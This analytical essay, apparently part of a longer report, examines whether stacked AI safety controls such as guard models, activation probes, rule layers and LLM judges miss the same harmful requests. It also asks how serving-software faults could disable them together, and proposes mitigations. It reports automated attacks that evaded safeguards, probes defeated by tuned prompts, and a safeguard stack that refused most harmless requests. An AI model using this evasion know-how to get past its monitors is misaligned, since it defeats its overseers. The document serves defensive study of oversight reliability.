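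Randomness alone also changes refusals, which makes engines hard to compare. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated the same prompts with different random seeds and temperatures. The decision to refuse changed at least once on 18% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B and on 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. Running each prompt once on vLLM and once on SGLang would therefore show many differences even if both engines worked correctly. If a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts, the difference between two separate samples of 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop to 88% on one engine could easily be chance. Using the same prompts on both engines and repeating each one many times would give a clearer result.

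*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the one direct test of how formatting affects guard models, ran five guards with seven prompt templates, most of them designed for other guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while less accurate guards tended to be more sensitive to the template. gpt-oss-safeguard depends on its own format, so an operator can't assume that one guard will tolerate a formatting error because another does. All seven templates were complete and deliberately written, so the test didn't cover the damage that a serving fault causes, such as a prompt that ends before the guard's turn begins.

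## Whether stacked guardrails miss the same cases

The argument's fifth premise is that backup controls do not catch what other controls miss. Two studies from 2026 tested this on working software. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated attacks against seven safeguards around a chat model and found that most of the seven added very little. Yang had one rule layer and four language models judge the same list of actions. The language models missed many of the same actions, but the rule layer mostly missed different ones.

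### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main target was Vicuna 7B, a small, older open-weight model with weak safety training. They chose a weak model on purpose, because nobody can measure whether two controls fail together if the controls hardly ever fail. They then repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more often. The attacks tried to get each model to carry out 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The safeguards were:

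- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable
- a filter that looks for unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- an activation probe at a middle layer of the target model
- an activation probe at an early layer
- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority of the replies

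Alotaibi and Ahmed asked three questions about this stack, and they warn that an answer to one can't stand in for another.

The researchers first asked whether the same harmful behaviours are vulnerable behind each safeguard. The attacker tuned its prompts to one safeguard at a time, and the researchers recorded which of the 100 behaviours it obtained. Between pairs of safeguards other than the guard model, the correlation φ was between 0.488 and 0.646. This may not reflect weaknesses shared by the safeguards, because three runs of the same attack with no safeguard correlated with one another at 0.620 on average. Some behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others, so any two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model of input difficulty would predict.

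Five of the 21 pairs lay above that baseline, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094, so no pair clearly exceeded it. When one of the researchers relabelled several hundred of the replies by hand, those five pairs dropped below it. The safeguards still missed some of the same cases, but the experiment can't trace this overlap to anything in the safeguards themselves. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjusting for how easily the undefended model could be made to produce each behaviour.

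To test whether two controls miss the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 of the finished attack prompts through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, the middle probe 30, the unusual-token filter 7, and the improbable-text filter and the early probe none. These last two gave the same results as no safeguard, and their φ was exactly 1, which would normally suggest that they share every blind spot. Two controls switched off by a software fault would also have a φ of 1 on these prompts, so an operator who measures φ needs an undefended run for comparison.

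Last, they asked what gets through the assembled stack. They left out the guard model for one set of tests because it blocked so much that the other six hardly mattered. The table compares what happened with what an operator might have expected:

| Six safeguards without the guard model | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Estimate from multiplying the six individual rates | 14% |
| Estimate from behaviours on which all six failed separately | 47.3% |
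| Assembled stack, as measured | 57.3% |
| Best of the six alone | 64.7% |
| No safeguard | 74% |

The 47.3% estimate was too low even though it allowed for overlap between the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions. The standing instruction and the aggregator change what the model receives or how it answers, so a safeguard may behave differently inside the stack than it did alone. None of the four pairs of safeguards they assembled did better than its stronger member. On Llama 2, the six-part stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with an estimated 1.3%, while its best member alone let through 5.3%.

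When the stack included the guard model, 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. The guard model therefore provided nearly all the protection. If a serving fault disabled it and an attacker adapted to its absence, the success rate would rise to about 57%, even with six safeguards still running. The fifth premise therefore holds for at least this stack.

Even the guard model was less reliable against a second kind of automated attack, which got past it 19% of the time, rather than 3%, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain wording but none of the prompts that the attacker had tuned against it.

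The full stack of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, while Vicuna alone refused 8. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, only 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them, so the stack refused 23 that no single safeguard would have. A shop could not run an assistant like that, and would probably remove layers or loosen their thresholds.

### One rule layer and four model judges

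Yang studied a different setting, in which a control decides whether an AI agent may take a proposed action, such as deleting a database. Yang gave the same 1,119 actions, 560 of them labeled "block", to five controls: a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude). No attacker adapted to the controls, so the results apply to this list of actions, not to the worst case.

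Two of the Claude judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their misses had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 29 (5.2%) did. When one of these judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rule layer missed 75 actions, and one of the two judges missed only 7 of those (9%), slightly below that judge's usual rate. This is the kind of result that would refute the fifth premise.

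To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. This is the number of independent controls, all with the same typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two controls is the square root of their product. Then:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

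For the two Claude judges, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so the count is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The count would be 2 if the judges were independent and 1 if they always missed the same actions. The second judge therefore added about a third as much as an independent judge would have.

The lowest possible score rises above 1 when the miss rates differ. If one filter misses 1% of requests, another misses 10%, and the worse one catches nothing extra, the formula still gives 1.33. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score next to each result. For pairs of judges, this minimum was never above 1.17 under the stricter of two definitions of a miss.

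The definitions differ because a control could also send an action to a person for review. The lenient definition treats that as a catch, while the strict one counts it as a miss because nothing has stopped the action yet. These are the results under the strict definition:

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Dangerous actions that every control missed, out of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 27 to 53 |
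| All four judges | 1.65 | 19 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 7 to 14 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 2 |

Under the strict definition, the rule layer with any one judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. Under the lenient definition, which counts a request for review as a catch, the four judges together missed only 5, and three of the four rule-and-judge pairs missed more. Most of the change comes from GPT-5.5, which flagged 47 of the dangerous actions for review. The strict figures apply to an operator with nobody available to do those reviews.

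The rule layer had some advantages in this test. Its developers had tuned it on the benchmark that supplied 300 of the 1,119 actions. Another 630 came from the same project, whose team had added rules when those cases exposed gaps. The rules weren't written for the remaining actions, which came from areas such as cloud accounts and databases, and the rule layer missed 46 of the 87 dangerous ones. Yang also tested the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another team. Every control missed most of the scripts, and when the rule layer was paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

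Yang does not claim that the rule layer and the judges are independent. A test planned in advance to show independence failed, and most of the pairs had too few joint misses for it to succeed. An attacker who knew the rules could also write an action that matched none of them, leaving the judge as the only control.

The study also accidentally produced an example of a silent change to a safety control. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field in each reply that named the model. The replacements affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the set that the rules weren't written for and 32% of those in the benchmark used to tune the rules. An operator using a hosted guard model would miss such a change unless it logged that field.

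### Why a better score can add nothing

Suppliers normally advertise how much a guardrail catches when tested alone. Yang found that this figure is a poor guide to what the guardrail adds to a stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang added the rule layer to each of the four possible stacks of three judges, it caught 86 actions that the stacks had missed, both with and without the extra rules. That total is summed over the four stacks, so one action can count more than once.

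The extra rules had caught only actions that the judges were already catching. But a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, still added nine catches. A fourth judge added 22, far fewer than the rule layer did, although the two had similar miss rates on their own. A new control's value to an operator therefore depends on how many of the current stack's misses it would catch.

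### Errors shared by models from different developers

Three of Yang's judges came from Anthropic, so their overlap might partly come from sharing a developer. To check, Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions. Under the strict definition, its pairings with each of the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers, no better than a pair of Claude models.

Other measurements also find overlapping errors across developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the study behind the 60% agreement figure that Gradient Institute cites, reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the overlap might grow as models improve. A list of suppliers doesn't always reveal this overlap. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither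 company had announced any connection between the models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation (φ) between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's count shouldn't be compared directly with Yang's, because Kohli's applies to panels that take a majority vote, in which wrong judges can outvote a right one, while Yang's applies to stacks in which any one control can block. Kohli also took the majority view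 of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole stack fails. Suppose three filters each miss half of all requests, and φ is zero for every pair. If the filters are fully independent, all three will miss an eighth of requests together, but the same pairwise figures also allow a quarter or none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and reports a practical example. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2% of problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

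Using models from different developers helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. When they read the models' verdicts with one kind of activation probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with a second kind of probe it was slightly higher. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the developers differed.

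This is compatible with Yang's finding that accuracy alone predicts little, because Gorbett and colleagues compared only controls based on language models. Among similar controls, picking the more accurate one is a sensible way to reduce joint misses, but Yang's largest gains came from adding a control that worked in a different way.

The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers. Two probes jointly accepted fewer false claims, 9.1% compared with 13.3% for written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no correct answers. If two models both accept that one number is larger than another and also that it is smaller, both have accepted the same false claim. Counting such cases gives only a minimum for the shared errors, because when both models accept the false claim and reject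 the true one, the result looks the same as a correct verdict.

The evidence is weaker for the largest commercial models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident wrong answers on hard science questions, but the comparison covered only 46 questions and the result was not statistically significant.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *NRT-Bench* that the weaknesses of the four models they tested barely overlap. They put the models, each from a different developer, in charge of a simulated nuclear control room and replayed the same 149 recorded attack sessions against each. Every model lost control of a safety function in about 9% to 12% of the sessions. Fifty sessions caused at least one model to lose control, but no session did this to all four.

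None of the 149 sessions defeated all four models, which is what we would expect if the models failed independently at these rates. The number of sessions that defeated at least two models is more informative. There were 13, compared with about nine expected from independent failures. The excess is small enough to be chance, and much smaller than the overlap between Yang's judges. Recorded attacks may exploit the quirks of particular models, whereas a hard exam question is hard for most of them. If so, exam results would exaggerate how often guardrails from different developers miss the same attack. An attacker who could adapt to all four models might still find an approach that worked on every one.

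Lee and colleagues also tested ten guardrail layers around two of these models. Switching on all ten lowered GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 27% to 20%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 36% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails acted only on requests in a recognisable structure, and that the Claude model more often wrote its harmful instructions as ordinary prose. Similarly, the tool calls in Wang and Sang's experiments went unread because the program was looking for a format that the model didn't use.

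### What would test a shared software fault

These studies measured which inputs the controls missed while the software stayed the same, so they did not test what happens when a library that two controls share goes wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards' common dependence on one target model to explain their overlap. They write that testing this would require changing the shared part while keeping the safeguards fixed, which their experiment didn't do. Yang could not vary the serving software because the judges ran on their developers' own services.

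Yang's rule layer and judges missed largely different actions, but a fault in a gateway that called both could still disable them together. Testing them on a normal day would reveal little about how they perform during such a fault. For example, if two judges jointly miss 5.2% of dangerous actions, and a faulty update makes both approve everything on one day in a hundred, their joint miss rate averages about 6.1% over time. A test would measure 100% on the day of the fault and 5.2% on any other day.

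Researchers have done only part of the experiment needed here. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same model weights on six inference engines and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B resisted them consistently, but for a small DeepSeek model the success rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between the best and worst engines. The choice of engine can therefore change how safely a model behaves, even without a known fault. But the study tested each model without a guard model, so it couldn't show whether two controls weaken together.

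*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) put faults into one stage of a layered gateway that screens tool calls for prompt injection. One fault imitated a broken tokenizer by replacing most of the information in the stage's scores with noise. A monitor that measured the quality of the model's scores was the best way to detect this. Another fault, in the program around the model, stopped the stage from ever releasing anything. The same monitor could not detect this fault because the model had not changed. These faults affected a single stage, so they don't show whether two stages would fail together. Testing that would require putting a fault into software that both stages share.

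An operator could run such a test with an assistant and a guard model on separate copies of one engine. The faults should be real ones, such as the missing turn marker that affected Kimi K2 or the stale cache data that GRIEF found. The experimenter would put the fault in neither copy, in the assistant's copy, in the guard's copy, and then in both, and send the same harmful requests each time. Suppose that in normal operation the assistant complies with 10% of these requests and the guard misses 10%, and that the fault doubles each rate. If the two otherwise fail independently, the share of requests that get past both would be:

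| | Guard's engine normal | Guard's engine faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's engine normal | 1% | 2% |
| Assistant's engine faulty | 2% | 4% |

Running the guard on a different engine would then keep the figure at 2% instead of 4%. If the figure were well above 4% with both copies faulty, the fault would also be making the assistant and the guard fail on the same requests. The test wouldn't have to be very large, because with 1,000 harmful requests in each run, the difference between 2% and 4% is about 2.6 times its standard error.

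The test would have to allow for ordinary variation in replies. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 identical prompts, with the model always choosing the top-scoring token, 6.3% of the replies changed because the software had grouped the requests differently. Each request would need several repeats, and the weights, numerical precision and chips should stay the same as far as possible. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) used this approach to compare five serving frameworks, but Ollama needed converted weights, which could explain some of the differences in its results.

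The test should also include harmless requests, because a guard that blocks everything after a fault has failed closed, which doesn't support the argument. The experimenter should also record the exact text that reaches the guard. Liao proposes "canary contracts" for a similar purpose. These are regression tests that check whether a safety control still receives the evidence it was built to use. A rule layer outside the engine would make a useful comparison, since a fault in the engine shouldn't change the rule layer's verdict on a given text. Faults in the gateway would need separate runs because they could make the rule layer fail too.

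## Whether different software would help, and what else would

The argument's sixth premise is that running different software would lower the total risk. How much a second engine protects a guard is unknown, because no one has run an experiment like the one just proposed. The closest evidence comes from blockchains, web proxies and operating systems, where people have run different programs for the same job for years.

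### Where different programs limited a failure

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly. Each operator runs one of several separately written programs, called clients, that follow the same rules. On 4 December 2025, nearly every computer running the client Prysm became too slow to do its work. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, a stream of votes from machines that had fallen behind the network triggered the slowdown. Prysm checked each such vote by rebuilding an earlier state of the network, and some computers were rebuilding the same state more than 700 times at once. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month without causing trouble.

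For about four and a half hours, the network missed 18.5% of its blocks, and participation fell as low as 75%. The other clients kept working, and Ethereum's users noticed little. If Prysm had run more than a third of the network, Ethereum would temporarily have been unable to make new blocks permanent. A bug in a client that runs more than two-thirds of the network could make an invalid record permanent. Having different clients helped because Ethereum's rules let a large majority of the network continue without the rest. A second serving engine helps in the same way only if the deployment stays safe when either engine fails.

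Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies, had an outage the next day that affected only one of its two proxy programs. Engineers had switched off an internal testing tool, and the change exposed an error that had gone unnoticed in the older program for years. Customers who were on that program and used a particular set of rules lost service for about 25 minutes, and they accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The newer program, written in Rust, did not have the error. Cloudflare was running both programs because it was partway through replacing the older one, not as a safety measure. The change had reached every server within seconds, so a gradual release would also have limited the damage.

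Evidence from operating systems covers many more flaws. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) counted how many of the 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded for 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011 affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs. Debian, a version of Linux, shared none with Windows Server 2008. OpenBSD, with 153 recorded flaws, and Windows 2000, with 495, shared three. By the published table, nine pairs had no flaw in common, and the number rises to 18 if the count leaves out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker can't exploit over a network.

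Related systems shared far more flaws. Windows Server 2003 and 2008 had 282 in common, 84% of all those recorded for the newer system. Garcia and colleagues treat their results as encouraging but not definitive, because the database is incomplete and sometimes fails to list old versions that a flaw affects. That would make systems look more different than they are. On the other hand, an attacker may need a separate program to exploit a shared flaw on each system.

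### Alternatives that overlap

A second engine could still share flaws with the first, as the same study found with operating systems. One flaw affected three versions of Linux and two of Windows because it was in BIND, a program for looking up internet names that could run on all of them. Another affected six operating systems because of how they handled TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections.

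Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, suspect that the earlier study missed a large part of the overlap. The database lists the Linux kernel, the core that every version of Linux uses, as a separate product. When they included the kernel's flaws, Novell's version of Linux and Ubuntu shared 330 flaws between 2012 and 2017. Of these, 301 were in the kernel, so a comparison that left it out would have missed most of the overlap. Windows shared no flaws with the other five systems in the study.

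The chip kernels in AI serving software are a different thing with the same name, but they raise the same problem. vLLM, SGLang and MLC-Engine all include the FlashInfer library, according to the paper that introduced it, *FlashInfer*. NVIDIA also now releases its fastest kernels through FlashInfer, including some from its own engine, TensorRT-LLM. An operator who moves a guard model from vLLM to TensorRT-LLM to avoid a kernel error could therefore end up running the same kernel.

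A flaw in XGrammar, the output-format library, has already affected one engine, vLLM. In April 2025, OSV (2025) warned that outsiders could bring down any system that used XGrammar on their requests. Six days later, OSV published a separate notice for vLLM, *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* (2025). The flaw could only stop the service, so it would have removed a safety control only where the gateway failed open.

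Programs with no code in common can still share a wrong setting. In February 2025, three separately written Ethereum clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) accepted the same invalid block on a test network called Holesky. *The Pectra Holesky Incident* (Seri-Levi) reports that all three had the wrong value for one address. Together they ran more than two-thirds of the network, so most of it voted for the invalid block, and for a long period afterward Holesky could not make blocks permanent. The developers corrected the address quickly, but that did not undo the votes. The equivalent in AI serving would be a wrong chat template in the files a developer publishes with a model, because every engine that reads those files would build the same faulty prompt.

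Separately written programs may also fail on the same difficult input, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. In May 2023, a flood of outdated votes overwhelmed two Ethereum clients, Prysm and Teku. Prysm ran only about a third of the network, but participation fell to 30.7%. Another client, Lighthouse, stayed up because its developers had chosen to drop such votes. Prysm's developers had kept them so that their client could find the right record if the network split, and they note that Lighthouse's choice could have caused trouble in that case. Rewriting Prysm in another language would not have given it Lighthouse's protection, which came from a different decision about how to handle outdated votes.

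A lab that wants a second engine for protection should check whether the two engines share kernels, an output-format library, model definitions or template files. llama.cpp shares much less with vLLM than SGLang does. But llama.cpp needs the model's weights in a converted form, so the lab would have to test the guard model again from the beginning.

### More code to secure and repair

Birman and Schneider worried that a mixed network gives an attacker more ways in. Gorbenko and colleagues put numbers on this for a website that runs on three versions of Linux at once. A proxy sends every request to all three servers and compares their answers. To stop the service, an attacker has to disable all three. To make the site give a false answer, the attacker has to corrupt two, because the proxy goes with the majority. To steal data, one is enough. The table counts the flaws that an attacker could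 have used over a network for each purpose:

| | Stop the service | Falsify answers | Steal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu alone | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| Red Hat alone | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Novell alone | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| All three together | 24 | 99 | 577 |

Using three systems removed most of the ways an attacker could stop the service but created many more ways to steal data. The combination was no better than Novell alone at preventing false answers. The counts unrealistically treat every flaw as equally useful to an attacker, but the pattern follows from the design.

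Running the guard model on a different engine from the assistant makes harmful answers less likely to reach users but customers' messages more likely to leak. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the assistant produces it and the guard misses it, and a single software flaw is less likely to cause both failures when the two run on different engines. But both engines read the customers' messages, so a break-in at either can expose them. A second engine therefore makes more sense for a lab that worries mainly about misuse than for one that worries mainly about leaks.

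A lab that uses two engines also has to wait for repairs to both. In Gorbenko and colleagues' data, the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its repair ranged from 89 days for Ubuntu to 130 for Red Hat. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they treat the date a flaw's full entry appeared in the database as the date of its repair. Serious flaws took no less time to repair than minor ones. A lab that moved its guard from vLLM to SGLang in July 2026, when SGLang had several publicly known, unpatched flaws, might have made the guard easier to attack.

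Using several serving systems also makes bugs harder to diagnose, as happened with Anthropic's three serving bugs. InfoQ points out that the company has to check every infrastructure change on all of its platforms. Anthropic was still adding an affected model to its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. However, once engineers suspect the serving software, they can compare it with a second engine, which helped with about half of the errors that Gu and colleagues studied.

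### The case for one well-kept project

Developers who test a second engine have less time for the first. vLLM's release process shows what a large project can do with concentrated effort. Luu, who works for the company vLLM's founders set up, reports that the project accepted 1,918 code changes in June 2026, or about 64 a day. Its full test suite has 266 jobs, which run on chips from several manufacturers. Partner organisations lend many of these chips, and the fleet is worth millions of dollars a year. A smaller project would struggle to get the same access to hardware.

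vLLM aims to publish a new version every two weeks. On a Monday, the release manager picks the recent state of the code with the best test results. Developers can add selected fixes until Wednesday, and after that only repairs for problems in the candidate itself. Each candidate has to pass the full test suite, a set of speed benchmarks and a set of accuracy tests. If none passes by the end of the week, the release waits.

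Between releases, a program runs the whole test suite every night, looks for new failures and tries to find the change that caused each one. It identifies both the failure and the change correctly about 70% of the time, and proposes undoing about 1.5 changes a day. Faults often get into the main code, but developers remove many of them before most users install the affected version.

vLLM added the speed and accuracy tests after version 0.20.0 broke OpenAI's gpt-oss models on some Blackwell setups and made DeepSeek V4 much slower on another Nvidia system. The release had passed the project's ordinary tests because none of them ran those models from start to finish on that hardware. The project had to publish two emergency fixes within days. It now runs a selection of models every night on four kinds of chip, with mathematics and science questions and a test of tool calling.

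That nightly run covers 17 combinations of model and chip, while vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures. None of the models Luu lists is a guard model, and none of the tests measures refusals. A release could pass every check and still make gpt-oss-safeguard approve everything, although the tests on the closely related gpt-oss would probably catch some faults. Luu also acknowledges that the list used to choose tests for each change goes out of date quickly, and that the developers can't yet tell whether their tests reach every part of the code.

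Adding a guard model to the tests as an eighteenth combination would take little effort and would benefit everyone who serves a guard on vLLM. An organisation that put the same effort into moving its own guard to another engine would protect only itself. This is the best argument for many organisations sharing one engine, but it depends on somebody adding the test.

### One lab, one engine, two models

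Suppose a lab serves an assistant that can run commands on a customer's computer, and a guard model that checks the assistant's proposed actions. Both run on the newest release of vLLM, on separate machines, behind the same gateway. The lab could move the guard to a different serving engine. It could give the program that carries out the commands a list of actions it must refuse. Or it could install each vLLM release on the guard's machine two weeks after installing it on the assistant's.

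| Change | Faults it removes | Faults it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on another engine | For the guard, faults in vLLM's own scheduler, parsers and prompt-building code, old or new, and malicious vLLM releases | Errors in shared kernels or model files, gateway faults, actions that both models misjudge | A second set of updates, tests and security flaws |
| Rule layer | None in the engine, but the listed actions stay blocked whatever the engine does | Harmful actions that match no rule | Staff to write and revise the rules, and some harmless actions blocked |
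| Guard two weeks behind | New faults and malicious releases that someone discovers within two weeks | Old flaws, gateway faults, and new faults that nobody notices in time | Two versions to run, and late repairs unless urgent ones skip the wait |

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people find a fault. If the assistant's machine runs a faulty release for D days before anyone notices, and the guard's updates are L days behind, both machines have the fault for D − L days, or not at all if D is smaller than L. With a two-week delay, a fault like those in version 0.20.0, which developers repaired within days, would never reach the guard. A fault that took two months to find, as some errors with Gemma 3 did, would affect both machines for about six and a half weeks.

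A delay doesn't protect against flaws that have been in the code for years. Gorbenko and colleagues found that 62 of the 63 flaws recorded for macOS 10.13 were also in version 10.8, which was about five years older. Garcia and colleagues found no shared flaws in 85% of the pairs they formed from 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat, which would suggest that pairing old and new versions works well. But the database's poor coverage of old versions could explain much of the difference between the two results, in which case the macOS figure is the safer guide.

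Some invented but plausible numbers show how the three changes compare. As in the proposed experiment, the assistant goes along with 10% of harmful requests on a normal day and the guard misses 10%, so 1% get past both. Assume that each engine has an unnoticed fault on 5% of days, and that faults in different engines strike independently. Assume also that the two-week delay spares the guard half of the faulty days, and that the rule layer stops half of whatever gets past both models. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeed, first if a fault doubles both models' error rates, then if it makes the assistant refuse nothing and the guard approve everything:

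| | Faults double the error rates | Faults disable both models |
|---|---|---|
| Same engine, same release | 1.15% | 5.95% |
| Guard on another engine | 1.10% | 2.10% |
| Guard two weeks behind | 1.10% | 3.70% |
| Rule layer added | 0.58% | 2.98% |
| Rule layer and two-week delay | 0.55% | 1.85% |

If faults are mild, the choice of engine hardly matters, because most of the harmful requests that succeed do so on days when the software is working normally. The rule layer helps on those days too. If faults disable the models completely, a second engine helps more than the rule layer or the delay alone, but slightly less than the two together.

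The same arithmetic shows how unreliable the second engine can be before moving the guard to it no longer helps. With mild faults, the limit is about 10% of days, twice vLLM's rate. With disabling faults, moving the guard would still help if the new engine were faulty on a third of days. So the objection that a second engine brings its own flaws is strong when faults are mild but weak when they are disabling. Published evidence from serving engines covers many moderate errors but very few known to have disabled a safety control.

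A lab with only one team for its serving software would probably do best to add rules first, then the delay. Yang's results for rules paired with model judges support this order, at least against attackers who don't know the rules. A second engine makes more sense for a lab whose staff already know both engines and whose guard provides nearly all of its protection, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. If the gateway stops calling the guard and nobody notices, none of these changes helps except the rule layer, which would be the only check left because it sits in the program that carries out the commands.

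### Keeping the shared software and limiting the damage

Pinning software versions comes first because it lets the operator decide when anything changes. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image from the March attack. In October the official image was itself malicious, so an operator should pin an image by its exact fingerprint, not by a tag such as "latest". The operator then installs each new version on a few machines, checks them and continues in stages, with a faster process for security fixes.

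Settings need the same care as programs. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but it sent settings to its whole network at once. Bad settings changes caused the December outage and another in November. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for avoiding a repeat, puts settings through the same stages and automatically restores the old version if a check fails. For an AI operator, this would apply to chat templates, guardrail thresholds and the list of guardrails that the gateway calls. Changing one of these can do as much damage as a new engine release and often takes only a minute.

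Running each control on its own machine with its own credentials limits what an attacker who breaks into one can reach. The guard should run under its own account, with no key to the assistant's machine and no way to change the gateway's settings. The gateway should hold a key that lets it request verdicts from the guard but not replace the guard. This separation helps against stolen credentials and the pickle flaws, but it doesn't make faults less likely, and a faulty update will still reach both machines if the operator installs it on both.

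Cloudflare decided after its outages that many parts of its network should fail open. If the module that detects bots breaks, traffic will now pass without a proper score, because a company is usually worse off if its website disappears than if it gets some unwanted visitors. For an assistant that can delete files, letting requests through unchecked may do more harm than an outage. An operator can also set the rule by action, so that while the guard is down the assistant still answers questions about parcels, but refunds and deletions wait. Such a rule works only when the gateway detects the failure.

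An operator can find silent failures by continuously sending test requests that the guard should block. These requests should enter at the front of the gateway, as a customer's would, and the test should check whether each one was actually stopped. Checking only the guard's output is not enough, because a guard can detect forbidden text without blocking it, as a NeMo Guardrails detector did in Liao's example. The test requests should look like ordinary traffic to the software, because a bypass for recognised tests would hide faults.

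A guard that has stopped working altogether will fail the first batch. Smaller changes take more requests to detect. If the guard normally misses 10% of a set of test requests, 20 requests give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so a rise to 20% could easily be chance. With 400 requests, the standard error is 1.5 points and the same rise would be obvious. Including requests that the guard has always blocked also helps, since even one or two misses among them would be worth investigating. Harmless requests are useful too, because they show when a guard has started blocking everything.

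With a second log path, another part of the system keeps its own record. The application can log each request it sends and each action it carries out, and the guard's machine can log how many checks it received and the exact text of a sample. If the application made 10,000 requests and the guard received 6,000, something is bypassing the guard. As FutureSearch's billing failure showed, the alarm should also sound when the number of checks or blocks falls towards zero. The second log should not pass through the gateway or depend on the gateway's passwords. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November, when the outage took down a tool that its customers needed to log in and change their settings.

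Finally, an operator can use a second engine for comparison without serving customers on it. Each night, the lab could run the same few thousand stored requests through the guard on vLLM and on SGLang, and measure how often the verdicts differ. Some differences are normal, so the lab would look for a jump after an update. Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier compares services this way, but for answer quality rather than safety. The comparison costs far less than serving customers on two engines, and the second copy needs no access to live customer data, but it can't reveal an error that both engines share.

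### Who could see a shared failure coming

All of these measures work inside one organisation. To know that 60 organisations use the same faulty guardrail, someone needs information from all of them. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain why anyone rarely has complete information even about a single product. The companies that train the model, host it and build the application each see only the parts they manage. Auditors usually test the model alone or the finished application as a whole. They pay little attention to the parts in between, and neither kind of audit shows how those parts affect one another.

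Their example is a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot then responds as if to a crisis, and the company gets a formal report on what may have been a moment of stress. Each part does roughly what its maker intended. Using an open-weight model wouldn't solve the problem, because the programs around it can still be closed to inspection.

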